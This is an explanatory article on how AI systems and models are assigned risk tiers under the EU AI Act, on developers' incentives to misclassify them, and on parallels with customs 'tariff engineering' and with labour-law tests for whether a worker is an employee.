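# Functional tests and developer self-classification for AI risk tiers

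## What is an AI risk tier, and who decides which one a system is in?

An AI risk tier is a legal or company category that determines which duties apply to an AI system or model. The best-known tiers are in the European Union's AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives examples of the Act's four levels for AI systems. Social scoring is illegal. High-risk systems, such as those for medical diagnostics, have many duties attached. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is an AI, and a spam filter has few duties attached or none. In most cases, the company behind a system decides its level before any authority reviews it, which is called self-classification. A wrong result, whether accidental or deliberate, is a misclassification, and the usual worry is that a system ends up with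 lighter duties than it should have.

Lawmakers use tiers because one set of duties would be too heavy for most systems and too light for a few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes the aim as proportionality, meaning that the burden on a firm should match the risk it creates. Other fields use tiers too. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and US businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Most risks vary continuously but tiers have sharp cutoffs, so two nearly identical products can end up with very different obligations. Regulators also have to base the cutoff on something they can measure, which may match the real risk only loosely.

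The tiers carry very different obligations. For systems in the EU's lowest tier, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system (whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name) must govern the data behind it, write technical documentation, keep records, inform the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and reach adequate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system and a risk management system. For risk management, Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat this for as long as the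 system is in use.

### Systems by use, models by capability

The AI Act contains two separate schemes. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for AI systems depend on the risks they pose, and the rules for general-purpose models depend on the models' capabilities.

A system's risk tier depends mostly on its use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale, as with some machines and medical devices. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including software that sorts CVs for recruiters, tools that score exams, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. According to *AI Agents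 Under EU Law* (2026), the tier of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, depends on its field of application and not on its architecture. The same language model could be used in a spam filter and in a tool that ranks job applicants, and only the ranking tool would be high-risk.

The provider, however, describes the system's use. The Act calls this use the "intended purpose" and defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The company that would bear the heavier duties therefore writes most of the evidence on which its system's tier depends.

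A general-purpose model, like those behind OpenAI's GPT products or Google's Gemini, has no single use to classify because other companies can build many different applications on it. EU lawmakers therefore chose to classify these models by what they can do. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the top tier, as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

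The same product can rank high under one scheme and low under the other. A system that scores loan applicants can be high-risk even if it runs on a modest model that nobody would call a systemic risk. A spam filter stays in the lowest system tier even if it runs on one of the most capable models, whose developer has the heaviest model duties. Some developers have also written their own tiers into voluntary safety frameworks. These capability tiers tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and the company that wrote the framework usually decides when a model has reached a tier.

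### Three triggers

The main ways to assign an AI system or model to a risk tier are a declaration by its developer, a compute threshold, and a test of its behaviour.

Suppose a company sells software that files incoming job applications under the vacancy each one names. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software is high-risk by default. But the company may conclude that filing is a narrow procedural task that poses no significant risk, and declare the software not high-risk under an exception in Article 6(3). Article 6, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, requires the company to document this assessment before the software goes on sale, to register, and to give the document to a national authority if asked. The company's declaration takes effect without anyone else's approval.

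A compute threshold classifies a model by the amount of arithmetic used to train it, which the developer itself counts in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that EU law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may contest this with evidence about the model. A developer that budgets 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its next model can therefore know before training begins that the model will exceed the threshold. Under Article 52, in the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a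 training cost of $100 million.

In a behaviour-based test, evaluators might give a finished model a hundred programs with hidden security flaws and record how many it finds. If the model scores above a fixed threshold, it moves up a tier, because it could help an attacker. Bommasani and Singer's group mention performance at finding software vulnerabilities as one possible basis for a threshold, and compare it with the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product itself. Of the three triggers, this one is closest to the danger that lawmakers have in mind. But it can only be applied once the model exists, so a duty about how to choose the training data would take effect after the developer had chosen it.

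Bommasani and colleagues also consider whether an outsider can verify the result, which matters a good deal when developers classify their own systems. Other evaluators may be able to repeat a capability test, but to confirm a compute figure, they may need a way to monitor the computers that the developer used. However, methods for counting compute are fairly well settled, and there is much less agreement on which capability tests to trust. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a measure that is easier to verify and one that is easier to define.

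### Functional tests and behaviour-based tests

In law, a functional test is a rule under which a judge or regulator categorises a thing by what it actually does, whatever its maker calls it. A behaviour-based test is a technical measurement that may supply evidence for a functional test but cannot replace the rule. Many functional tests need no such measurement.

A rule the EU added in 2026 illustrates the difference. Under Article 6(1a), AI that serves solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, is not a safety component of a product. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. So a manufacturer cannot settle the matter by calling software in a machine a convenience feature if people would get hurt when it failed. This is a functional test, and an engineer who knows the machine might be able to apply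 it without running any benchmarks.

Whether recruiters follow the job applicant tool's rankings or ignore them depends on how they work, and logs, emails and interviews are better evidence of that than any score. For general-purpose models, the legal question is much closer to the technical one, because the legal category itself depends on capability. Article 51 expressly calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks.

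The rule on intended purpose is harder to place. On its face it is based on the provider's own words, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) move it some way towards a functional test. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote them. This approach still mainly involves comparing the provider's statements with one another, more than examining what customers do. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

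### The labour parallel

Labour courts have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Suppose a delivery firm has a driver sign a contract as an independent contractor. The label saves the firm money, because a contractor typically has no claim to a minimum wage, overtime pay or an employer's social insurance contributions. If the driver sues, the court examines who sets the hours and the price, whether the driver can turn down a job, and whether the driver really runs a separate business. If the facts are those of employment, the driver is an employee, whatever the two sides signed. Some American states presume employment unless the firm proves three separate conditions, a rule known as the ABC test.

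AI tiers are fairly similar, because the party that chooses the label also gains from the lighter one and knows the facts better than anyone who might check. But a court usually considers a driver's case after months of work, when it can examine rosters, messages and payments, whereas an AI provider classifies its system before sale, when there may be no customers whose conduct anyone could study.

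### Who classifies, on what evidence, and who checks

Any system of tiers has to settle who classifies first, on what evidence, who checks the result, and what follows from an error.

In the EU, the provider first assesses whether its system's use is high-risk, according to the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise this assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the EU AI Act requires outside assessments only in limited circumstances. A customer who changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and so has to classify the system too.

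Providers and developers also supply most of the evidence used to classify their systems and models. This includes the provider's documents for a system, with a written assessment if the provider claims an exception, and the developer's compute figures and test results for a model. The Commission can designate a model that nobody reported, and a scientific panel can alert it to one, but both need some way of finding out about such models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter of November 2026 from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that want stricter enforcement. They object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check compute use and evaluation results independently.

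There is some reason for the worry. Bommasani and Singer's group point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left firms to decide whether it applied to them. They warn that such a rule can fail through widespread "null compliance", where firms file nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they broke the rule or fell outside it. The EU's high-risk regime has no enforcement record to compare with this because its duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament timeline, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

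Providers will make some errors in good faith. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI and could not reach a firm answer for nearly 40 percent of them. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the share may be different now. Some of the difficulty remains, however. For example, it is still unclear whether an AI agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational training.

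Another provider may know what its system is for but redesign the product, or only the paperwork, to fit a lighter category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A firm may try to escape the Act altogether, to fit one of its exemptions, or to stay within the Act but in a tier with fewer duties. If the classification is too low, the system can reach the market without the oversight and documentation lawmakers intended, and the people it affects, such as rejected job applicants, may never find out. A classification that is too high burdens the provider and perhaps customers, who wait longer for a harmless product. How strictly the law should treat a wrong classification depends partly on which of these errors is more common and more harmful, and partly on whether a regulator can tell if a mistake was honest.

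## Why would a developer place its own system too low?

A developer that places its system in too low a tier avoids the cost of the heavier duties, at least until somebody notices. Not every low classification has that motive. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It might misunderstand the rules and sincerely conclude that the software isn't high-risk. It might see that the rules are vague and choose the reading that costs least to comply with. It might remove the ranking feature, so that the software belongs in a lower tier. Or it might keep the feature and tell the authorities that it doesn't exist. The company avoids the same duties in each case, but the law treats the four cases very differently.

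### Honest errors and convenient readings

Honest errors are likely because some of the classification questions are hard. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff as they classified AI systems with a web tool that turned the AI Act's rules into a series of questions. The researchers watched 11 people use the tool and then logged 67 others who used it alone, 21 of whom had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU product law covered their system and required an outside assessment. The answer can depend on the details of 20 separate laws. The term "safety component" also caused trouble, partly because EU machinery law defines it differently. An engineer who knew only the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing.

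The study gives no error rate, and some of the errors it describes would put a system in too high a tier. The tool's question about banned practices was about a system's intended use, but several participants thought of ways someone might misuse theirs.

A company that wants a low tier can exploit the same vagueness. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that the Article 6(3) exception requires someone to assess the concrete probability of significant harm to individuals. There is rarely one correct figure, so a company can choose a low one and defend it. From outside, this looks the same as an honest error. The difference may only show up in internal messages, such as a lawyer's warning that the company's reading of the exception would not hold up.

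The penalty depends on whether the provider misclassified its system deliberately. Under *Article 80* of the EU AI Act, an authority can have a provider fined if it declared a system not high-risk in order to circumvent the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake has to bring the system into compliance, and faces a fine under that article if it doesn't do so in time. The Act is stricter about carelessness by providers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission can fine under *Article 101* for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones.

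### Redesign and false statements

Redesigning a product to fit a lighter category is often lawful, but customs law has an example of where it becomes unlawful. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. From 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats before the vans left the port.

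A trade court accepted this as legitimate "tariff engineering" because the vans had seats when they arrived, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Wallach (2019), in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, wrote for the court that the passenger category covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", so judges had to consider intended use. What the opinion calls "sham rear seats" had no headrests and a cheaper cover than the seats in Ford's real passenger version. Ford also built each van to order, so it knew that nobody would sit in the rear seats.

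The customs law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) stresses that tariff engineering is still lawful after the ruling, so a company may design a product to qualify for a lower duty. By the same reasoning, a recruitment software company that really removes its ranking feature has done nothing wrong, and it may have removed the danger too. If it hides the feature behind a setting that customers switch on after the sale, its conduct is much closer to Ford's. The two courts' disagreement suggests that it can be hard to tell in advance whether a redesign is legitimate.

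Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, a company that answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This rule doesn't cover a dishonest assessment that no authority has asked to see.

### When does a low classification pay?

A simple model of deterrence compares the cost a company saves with the fine it can expect. Let c be the cost saved by classifying low, p the chance of detection, and F the fine. Classifying low pays when

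p × F < c,

or in other words when p is less than c / F.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian cite an upper estimate of €400,000 for c in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. The figure is shaky, since one of its two references is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, but it is good enough for an illustration. The Act caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and reserves its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, for banned practices. With a €15 million fine, classifying a system too low no longer saves money on average once the chance of detection reaches about 2.7%. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, and the break-even chance is only 0.13%.

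Small companies face much weaker deterrence because their cap is the lower of the two amounts. A company with turnover of about €16.7 million risks a fine of at most €500,000, so classifying low pays unless the chance of detection is at least 80%. If turnover is below about €13.3 million, the maximum fine is under €400,000, and classifying low would pay even if detection were certain. A small company's compliance costs are probably lower too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also cites an estimate that compliance adds up to 17% to development costs. For a product that cost €500,000 to develop, that would be €85,000, and with a €500,000 fine the break-even chance of detection would drop to 17%.

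The model leaves out several factors, which would shift the break-even chance in different directions. Authorities can impose less than the €15 million maximum. If they usually imposed a tenth of it, the break-even chance would rise from 2.7% to 27%. A company with a plausible reading of a vague rule might also win its case. If it puts its chance of winning at one half, its expected fine halves and the break-even chance doubles.

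Back liability makes low classification less attractive. If a company that gets caught must also pay for the work it skipped, it loses F + c, so classifying low pays only when p is less than c / (F + c). This hardly matters with a large fine but matters a lot with a small one:

| Fine (F) | Break-even chance, fine only | Break-even chance, fine plus €400,000 of skipped work |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 2.7% | 2.6% |
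| €1.5 million | 27% | 21% |
| €500,000 | 80% | 44% |

Ford's $365 million settlement consisted of about $183.5 million in lost duties and just over $181 million in penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford therefore paid roughly twice what the government said it owed. An importer that expected the same outcome if caught would still gain from misclassifying if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about one half. The settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vans, and it involved no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*.

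The settlement also came 11 years after the last of the disputed imports, and a penalty that far off weighs less in a company's decision. A high-risk classification can also delay a launch while the company completes the required work, and the lost sales add to c. Reputational risk, however, discourages developers from classifying a system too low. Yew and Judge (2025) note in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that exposing a company's profit-seeking practices can damage its reputation and bring legal action. For a company that sells to banks or hospitals, lost contracts could easily cost more than the fine.

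The biggest gap concerns lawful redesign. It carries no fine (F is zero), so a developer gains from it whenever it costs less than the duties it avoids, however good the regulator is at detection. Raising fines may therefore lead some developers who would have lied about their system to redesign it instead. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes such responses as rational when duties rise with assessed risk, and adds that firms may also move functions to other organisations or countries, or pass the risk on to their customers.

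Clearer rules could have a similar side effect. They should reduce honest errors and leave less room for convenient readings, but they also make it easier for a company to work out exactly how much it must change to escape a tier. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms that learn from experience and copy one another's profitable strategies. As the rules became easier to compute, more firms clustered near the legal boundary. Redesigning the rules to resist gaming, without increasing the regulator's budget, reduced both the clustering and the harm but did not eliminate either. These results depend on the behaviour the simulation assumes, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be under the AI Act.

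### Three levels of avoision

*Red Teaming AI Policy* gives examples of avoision at three levels: the Act's scope, its exemptions and its categories.

A company could try to keep its product outside the Act by having a person formally make each decision on the AI's advice, then arguing that the product lacks the autonomy required by the Act's definition of an AI system. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the product might be almost as dangerous as before. As a precedent, the paper cites seed producers' response when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that the law did not count as genetically modified.

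The Act exempts scientific research if research is the sole purpose, so a company could present commercial work as research and later use the results in products. The paper compares this with Japan's use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

At the level of categories, a company could try to avoid the high-risk duties for education by marketing an educational product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. This looks like one of the weaker strategies, because a product that students log in to is an AI system whatever model it runs on, and the Commission's draft guidelines would count the high-risk uses a company promotes as part of the product's intended purpose. A company could also keep a model under the compute threshold or choose tests on which the model does badly. A customer that adapts a high-risk system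 might write new prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it made no "substantial modification" and so did not become the provider.

The paper's historical example for this level is a Chrysler vehicle from 2001. According to the paper, Chrysler designed the vehicle to count as a light truck under environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid an import duty on trucks, and then tore out the rear seats to make it a truck again. The paper seems to have merged two cases, since the seat removal and the import duty match the allegations against Ford.

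Other reporting supports the Chrysler part. CBS News reported that regulators accepted the PT Cruiser, which shared a platform with a small car, as a truck once Chrysler had flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable. US fuel rules set an average for each maker's light trucks, so counting the economical PT Cruiser as a truck helped Chrysler offset its less efficient ones. Regulators later rewrote the test, and WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reported that the PT Cruiser would no longer qualify.

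*Red Teaming AI Policy* relies on such analogies because, as it acknowledges, there was little documented avoision of the AI Act when the paper appeared in 2025. It also notes that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might reject some of these strategies. The taxonomy therefore lists strategies to look for but doesn't show how common they are.

### Reasons to classify high

Developers also have reasons to choose the higher tier, including caution. A high classification has a fairly predictable cost, while a low one carries a small chance of a very large loss. For a company with billions in turnover, €400,000 is little compared with a fine of 3% of that turnover. The argument is much weaker for a small company, which has a lower maximum fine and may not be able to afford the higher tier.

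Publicity matters most for general-purpose models, because their developers compete on capability. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that researchers have an incentive to oversell benchmark results, and that the duties attached to the top tier create the opposite incentive. A developer that advertises record scores will find it awkward to tell the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. But this pressure has little effect on systems that the Act classifies by use, such as recruitment software, because calling them high-risk doesn't help sell them.

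Customers may trust a company more if it follows the stricter rules, but it can follow them voluntarily without placing its system in the higher tier. It can then advertise its good practice without risking a fine if it falls short. Some customers may prefer a product outside the high-risk tier, because organisations that use high-risk systems have duties of their own.

Companies can also use visible safety work to head off regulation. Yew and Judge argue that companies use evaluations and similar practices to direct regulators towards voluntary standards, although they don't claim that these practices are ineffective. A developer's public commitment to safety is therefore weak evidence that it has put its system in the right legal tier.

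## How do courts decide whether a worker is really an employee?

Courts in many countries decide whether a worker is an employee based on the facts of the work rather than the label in the contract. They disagree about which facts matter most, whether to weigh all the facts together or require particular ones, and which side has to prove them.

To compare the tests, suppose a courier firm's contract calls its driver an independent contractor. The driver owns the van, pays for fuel and insurance, chooses which days and routes to work, and can turn down deliveries. The driver may work for rival firms but never has. The firm finds the customers, sets the prices they pay, pays the driver a fixed fee per parcel, and can end the contract on three days' notice. Most of these details come from the Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about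 a delivery company that reclassified its employee drivers as contractors in 2004 to save money.

### Primacy of facts

The real relationship between the two sides prevails over the contract, a principle lawyers call "primacy of facts". The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, included it in Recommendation 198 in 2006, which says that a worker's status should depend primarily on the facts about the work and the pay, whatever the two sides have agreed to call their relationship. Signs of employment include working under another party's instructions, keeping set hours, using the other party's tools and bearing no financial risk. The Recommendation also invites countries to consider presuming employment when one or more such signs are present.

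The ILO's recommendations are not binding, but its conventions bind the countries that ratify them. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch, the convention requires governments to take measures to ensure that gig workers are classified correctly, based mainly on how they perform their work and how they earn their pay.

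The British case Autoclenz v Belcher (2011) shows how far a contract can differ from the facts. A group of car cleaners had signed contracts with Autoclenz as self-employed subcontractors. The contracts let them send a substitute and refuse any job, and didn't require the company to offer them work. But an employment tribunal found that nobody seriously expected them to send substitutes or refuse work. They also had to tell the company in advance if they couldn't come in. The UK Supreme Court held that they were employees. It said judges should consider all the circumstances to find the true agreement, including that one side may have had much more bargaining power when the contract was written.

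The same court went further in Uber v Aslam (2021). Uber's contracts presented the company as a booking agent for drivers who contracted directly with passengers. The court refused to start from those contracts because the drivers were claiming rights under legislation that protects people from terms a stronger party can impose. That legislation would achieve little if the stronger party could avoid it through the wording of a contract. In practice, Uber set the fares and contract terms, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, managed them through passenger ratings, and restricted their contact with passengers. The court held that the drivers were "workers", an intermediate category in British law whose members have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday but can't claim unfair dismissal.

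Primacy of facts doesn't help a worker when the company changes the facts as well as the contract. In 2017, the delivery company Deliveroo introduced a contract that gave its riders a very broad right to send a substitute, shortly before a hearing on whether a union could bargain for them. The tribunal found that the right was genuine and that riders could use it in practice. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court accepted that finding and ruled that the riders weren't in an employment relationship for the purposes of the union rights they claimed.

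### The control test

The control test comes from accident law. An employer had to pay for harm that an employee caused to a stranger, but usually not for harm that an independent contractor caused. Judges told the two apart by whether the hirer controlled the details of the work. Courts later used the test to decide which workers social legislation covered, although that legislation has a different purpose.

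The hirer's right to control the work usually matters more than how often it uses that right. In a 2014 case about newspaper carriers, California's highest court sent the dispute back because the trial judge had looked at differences in how the newspaper exercised control instead of what control it was entitled to exercise. A company that keeps the power to direct its workers can't escape the test just by leaving them alone.

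Courts also consider factors other than control. The US Supreme Court listed 12 in a 1992 case, Nationwide Mutual v. Darden. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a list of 20 in 1987. The IRS list includes whether the hirer trains the worker, sets the hours and the order of tasks, pays by the hour or by the job, supplies the tools, covers expenses, and can dismiss the worker. It also covers whether the worker can make a profit or a loss and whether they serve several firms at once. The IRS now groups the evidence under behavioural control, financial control and the relationship between the parties. It has no formula for combining the factors, so a worker with 11 signs of employment and nine of independence could still be a contractor.

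The results can be surprising. Using control and a list of secondary factors, California's highest court found in the 1940s that jockeys were employees and that a tradesman hired by a farmer to work on a new house was a contractor.

The courier driver would probably be a contractor under a test that gives control the most weight, mainly because the driver is free to choose days, routes and jobs. Owning the van and earning a fee per parcel also suggest a contractor. But the firm can end the contract at short notice, the work needs no rare skill, and delivery is the firm's regular business, so another judge could reasonably decide the driver is an employee.

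### The economic reality test

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the main US federal law on minimum wages and overtime, uses a broader definition, under which to "employ" someone includes to "suffer or permit" them to work. Lawmakers took the phrase from child labour laws, which applied to business owners who let children work for them without formally hiring them. In one early case, a manufacturer was liable for injuries to a boy whose father had hired him to oil the machinery.

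Federal courts consider whether a worker depends economically on the hirer or is really in business independently. They don't apply the definition literally, because that would make every plumber a shop lets in to fix a leak its employee. The usual factors are the hirer's control, the worker's investment and opportunity for profit or loss, the skill and initiative the work requires, how permanent the relationship is, and whether the work is an integral part of the hirer's business. A worker with other income can still be economically dependent on the hirer, under the express terms of the 2024 federal regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal rules.

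Under this test the courier driver is probably an employee. The deciding fact is that the driver has no chance to profit from business decisions, because the driver can't find customers or change prices and can earn more only by delivering more parcels. The indefinite contract and the driver's place in the firm's main business also suggest employment, while the driver's freedom and investment in a van count against it. The case is close. In 1947 the US Supreme Court considered the economic reality of coal deliveries under the Social Security Act and split 5–4 on whether the truck drivers were contractors.

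The US Department of Labor, which enforces the Act, has repeatedly changed its guidance on how to weigh these factors. *AI 2015 1* (2015), in which "AI" means "Administrator's Interpretation", concluded that most workers are employees under the Act. The department withdrew it in 2017. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department issued a rule in January 2021, under the first Trump administration, that put two "core" factors, control and the opportunity for profit or loss, above the rest. The Biden administration replaced that rule in 2024 with one that listed six factors and gave none of them extra weight. On 1 May 2025, the department told its staff to return to an earlier version of the test, according to Taft's *Agency Update*.

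The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule on 19 November 2026 that restores the two core factors and includes 14 worked examples. It takes effect on 22 January 2027. The rule doesn't change the tests in tax law or override state law, and courts can still interpret the Act themselves. The law firm Jackson Lewis says that under the February proposal, the core factors would generally settle most cases. For the courier driver, however, the two core factors seem to conflict, so skill, permanence and the driver's role in the business would matter more.

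The new rule also treats actual practice as more relevant than what the contract allows. This hurts a firm that relies on a driver's right to work for rivals when the driver has never used it, but it can help a firm that rarely uses its wide powers over drivers. Lockridge (2026) adds in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* that safety requirements and agreed delivery deadlines generally won't count as control that indicates employment. A courier firm could therefore insist on same-day delivery without weakening its case much.

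### From Borello to the ABC test

In the California case S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations (1989), a cucumber grower claimed that its harvesters were independent "sharefarmers". Nobody supervised their picking, they shared the proceeds of the crop, and they had agreed in writing that they weren't employees. The state's highest court found that they were employees anyway. The grower chose the crop, owned the land, arranged the sale and kept the accounts. The picking was too simple to need supervision, and payment by results gave the harvesters a reason to do it well. The court said a business can't escape its duties by "carving up its production process into minute steps" and then claiming that it doesn't control one of them.

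In Borello, the court kept the long list of factors but applied it in light of the purpose of the law in question. The judges considered whether the workers' compensation scheme was meant to protect people like the harvesters. The same worker could therefore be an employee under one law and a contractor under another.

In 2018 the Supreme Court of California adopted a stricter test in Dynamex for the state's wage orders, which set minimum wages, maximum hours and basic conditions such as meal breaks. A worker counts as an employee unless the hirer proves all three of these conditions:

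- **A:** the worker is "free from the control and direction" of the hirer in performing the work, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is "outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business"; and
- **C:** the worker is "customarily engaged in an independently established trade, occupation, or business", and it is in the same line of work as the job done for the hirer.

If the hirer fails to meet even one condition, the worker is an employee. A judge can start with whichever condition is easiest to decide. The court suggested that this will often be B or C, because condition A, control, is the hardest to assess.

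A hirer can fail condition A without supervising workers closely. Vermont's highest court considered a children's clothing company that supplied yarn and patterns to people who knitted at home, at any hour they liked. The court found that the company failed the condition because its patterns dictated what the knitters made and how.

The court explained condition B with the example of a shop that hires a plumber. Plumbing isn't the shop's business, so the plumber can be a contractor. Cake decorators who regularly work for a bakery don't meet the condition, because the bakery sells decorated cakes. Some states also let a hirer satisfy B by showing that the work happens away from all its premises. California left this alternative out because so many employees now work from home.

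Condition C requires that the worker actually have an independent business, not just permission to start one. A Massachusetts courier company lost on this point because it offered no evidence that a bicycle courier had customers, business cards or advertising of his own. Connecticut's highest court, however, sided with a company whose car repair appraisers had their own licences, home offices and equipment and looked for other work. The court did not treat the lack of proof that they had found any as decisive.

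In Dynamex, the court chose the test for classifying workers and decided that the delivery drivers could sue as a group, but it left the drivers' status for the lower court to decide. A background paper by the California State Assembly incorrectly says that the court found certain delivery drivers to be misclassified.

In January 2020, a state law, AB 5, extended the ABC test from the wage orders to most of California's labour code and to unemployment insurance. It exempted many occupations, including doctors, lawyers and architects, and some dealings between businesses. The Borello test generally still applies to these exemptions. Voters later exempted many app-based drivers through Proposition 22.

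### Two separate changes

The ABC test replaces a long list of factors with three conditions and puts the burden of proof on the hirer. A legislature could make either change without the other.

| | Worker generally has to prove employment | Hirer has to prove contractor status |
|---|---|---|
| Court weighs many factors | US federal rule of 2024 | Borello |
| A few factors settle most cases | US federal rule of 2026 | ABC test |

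The number of factors mainly affects how easily a firm or a worker can predict the outcome. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Suppose nobody kept records of whether the courier driver had other customers. The missing records hurt the driver if the driver has to prove dependence on the firm, but under condition C they hurt the firm, as they did the bicycle courier's employer. A firm that expects to carry this burden has a reason to check in advance whether its contractors really have businesses of their own, and to keep the evidence.

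The bigger of the two changes in California was that a hirer could no longer make up for a weak point with several strong ones. Under Borello, a delivery company could use the driver's freedom and ownership of the van to offset the fact that delivery was its whole business. Under the ABC test, that fact alone is enough for the company to lose. The burden of proof was less new, since the court acknowledged in Dynamex that hirers in the state had long had to prove that a worker was a contractor, in workers' compensation and other cases.

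### Where the answers part

The courier driver is therefore probably a contractor under the control test and an employee under the other two. The differences between the tests become clearer if the driver's circumstances change. Suppose the driver buys a second van, hires an assistant to drive it, finds other customers, and negotiates fees with the courier firm. Then suppose the driver's business stops working for the courier firm and makes occasional deliveries for a furniture maker whose customers normally collect their orders.

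| Situation | Control test | Economic reality test | ABC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One van, all work from the courier firm | Probably a contractor: the driver chooses days, routes and jobs | Probably an employee: the driver can earn more only by delivering more | Employee: delivery is the firm's usual business |
| Two vans, an assistant and other customers | Contractor | Probably a contractor: business decisions now affect profit | Employee: delivery is still the firm's usual business |
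| The same small business delivers for the furniture maker | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor, if the furniture maker proves all three conditions |

Critics of the ABC test object to results like the one in the second row, since most people would say this driver runs a business. The lawsuit against Dynamex didn't raise the problem directly, because the group of drivers who sued excluded anyone with their own employees or delivery customers. In California, AB 5's exemption for dealings between businesses might help such a driver, but only if the arrangement meets a long list of conditions.

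The furniture maker could still lose if it had hired the original driver, who had one van and no other customers. It might satisfy conditions A and B, but it would fail C because the driver would have no independent business. Letting drivers set their own hours can help a firm under the control test, but it does not help a firm that fails B or C.

### The EU presumption

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) creates a rebuttable presumption of employment for platform work, such as food delivery and ride-hailing through an app. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves that they are self-employed (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

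The EU's presumption of employment is weaker than the one in the ABC test. In California, the hirer has to prove that anyone it has hired is not an employee, whereas in the EU the presumption applies to a courier only if facts indicate direction and control. In 2021, the European Commission proposed that any two of five listed signs would trigger the presumption. The final text has no such list and refers instead to national law, collective agreements and practice, with consideration for the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The same courier could therefore trigger the presumption in one country but not in another.

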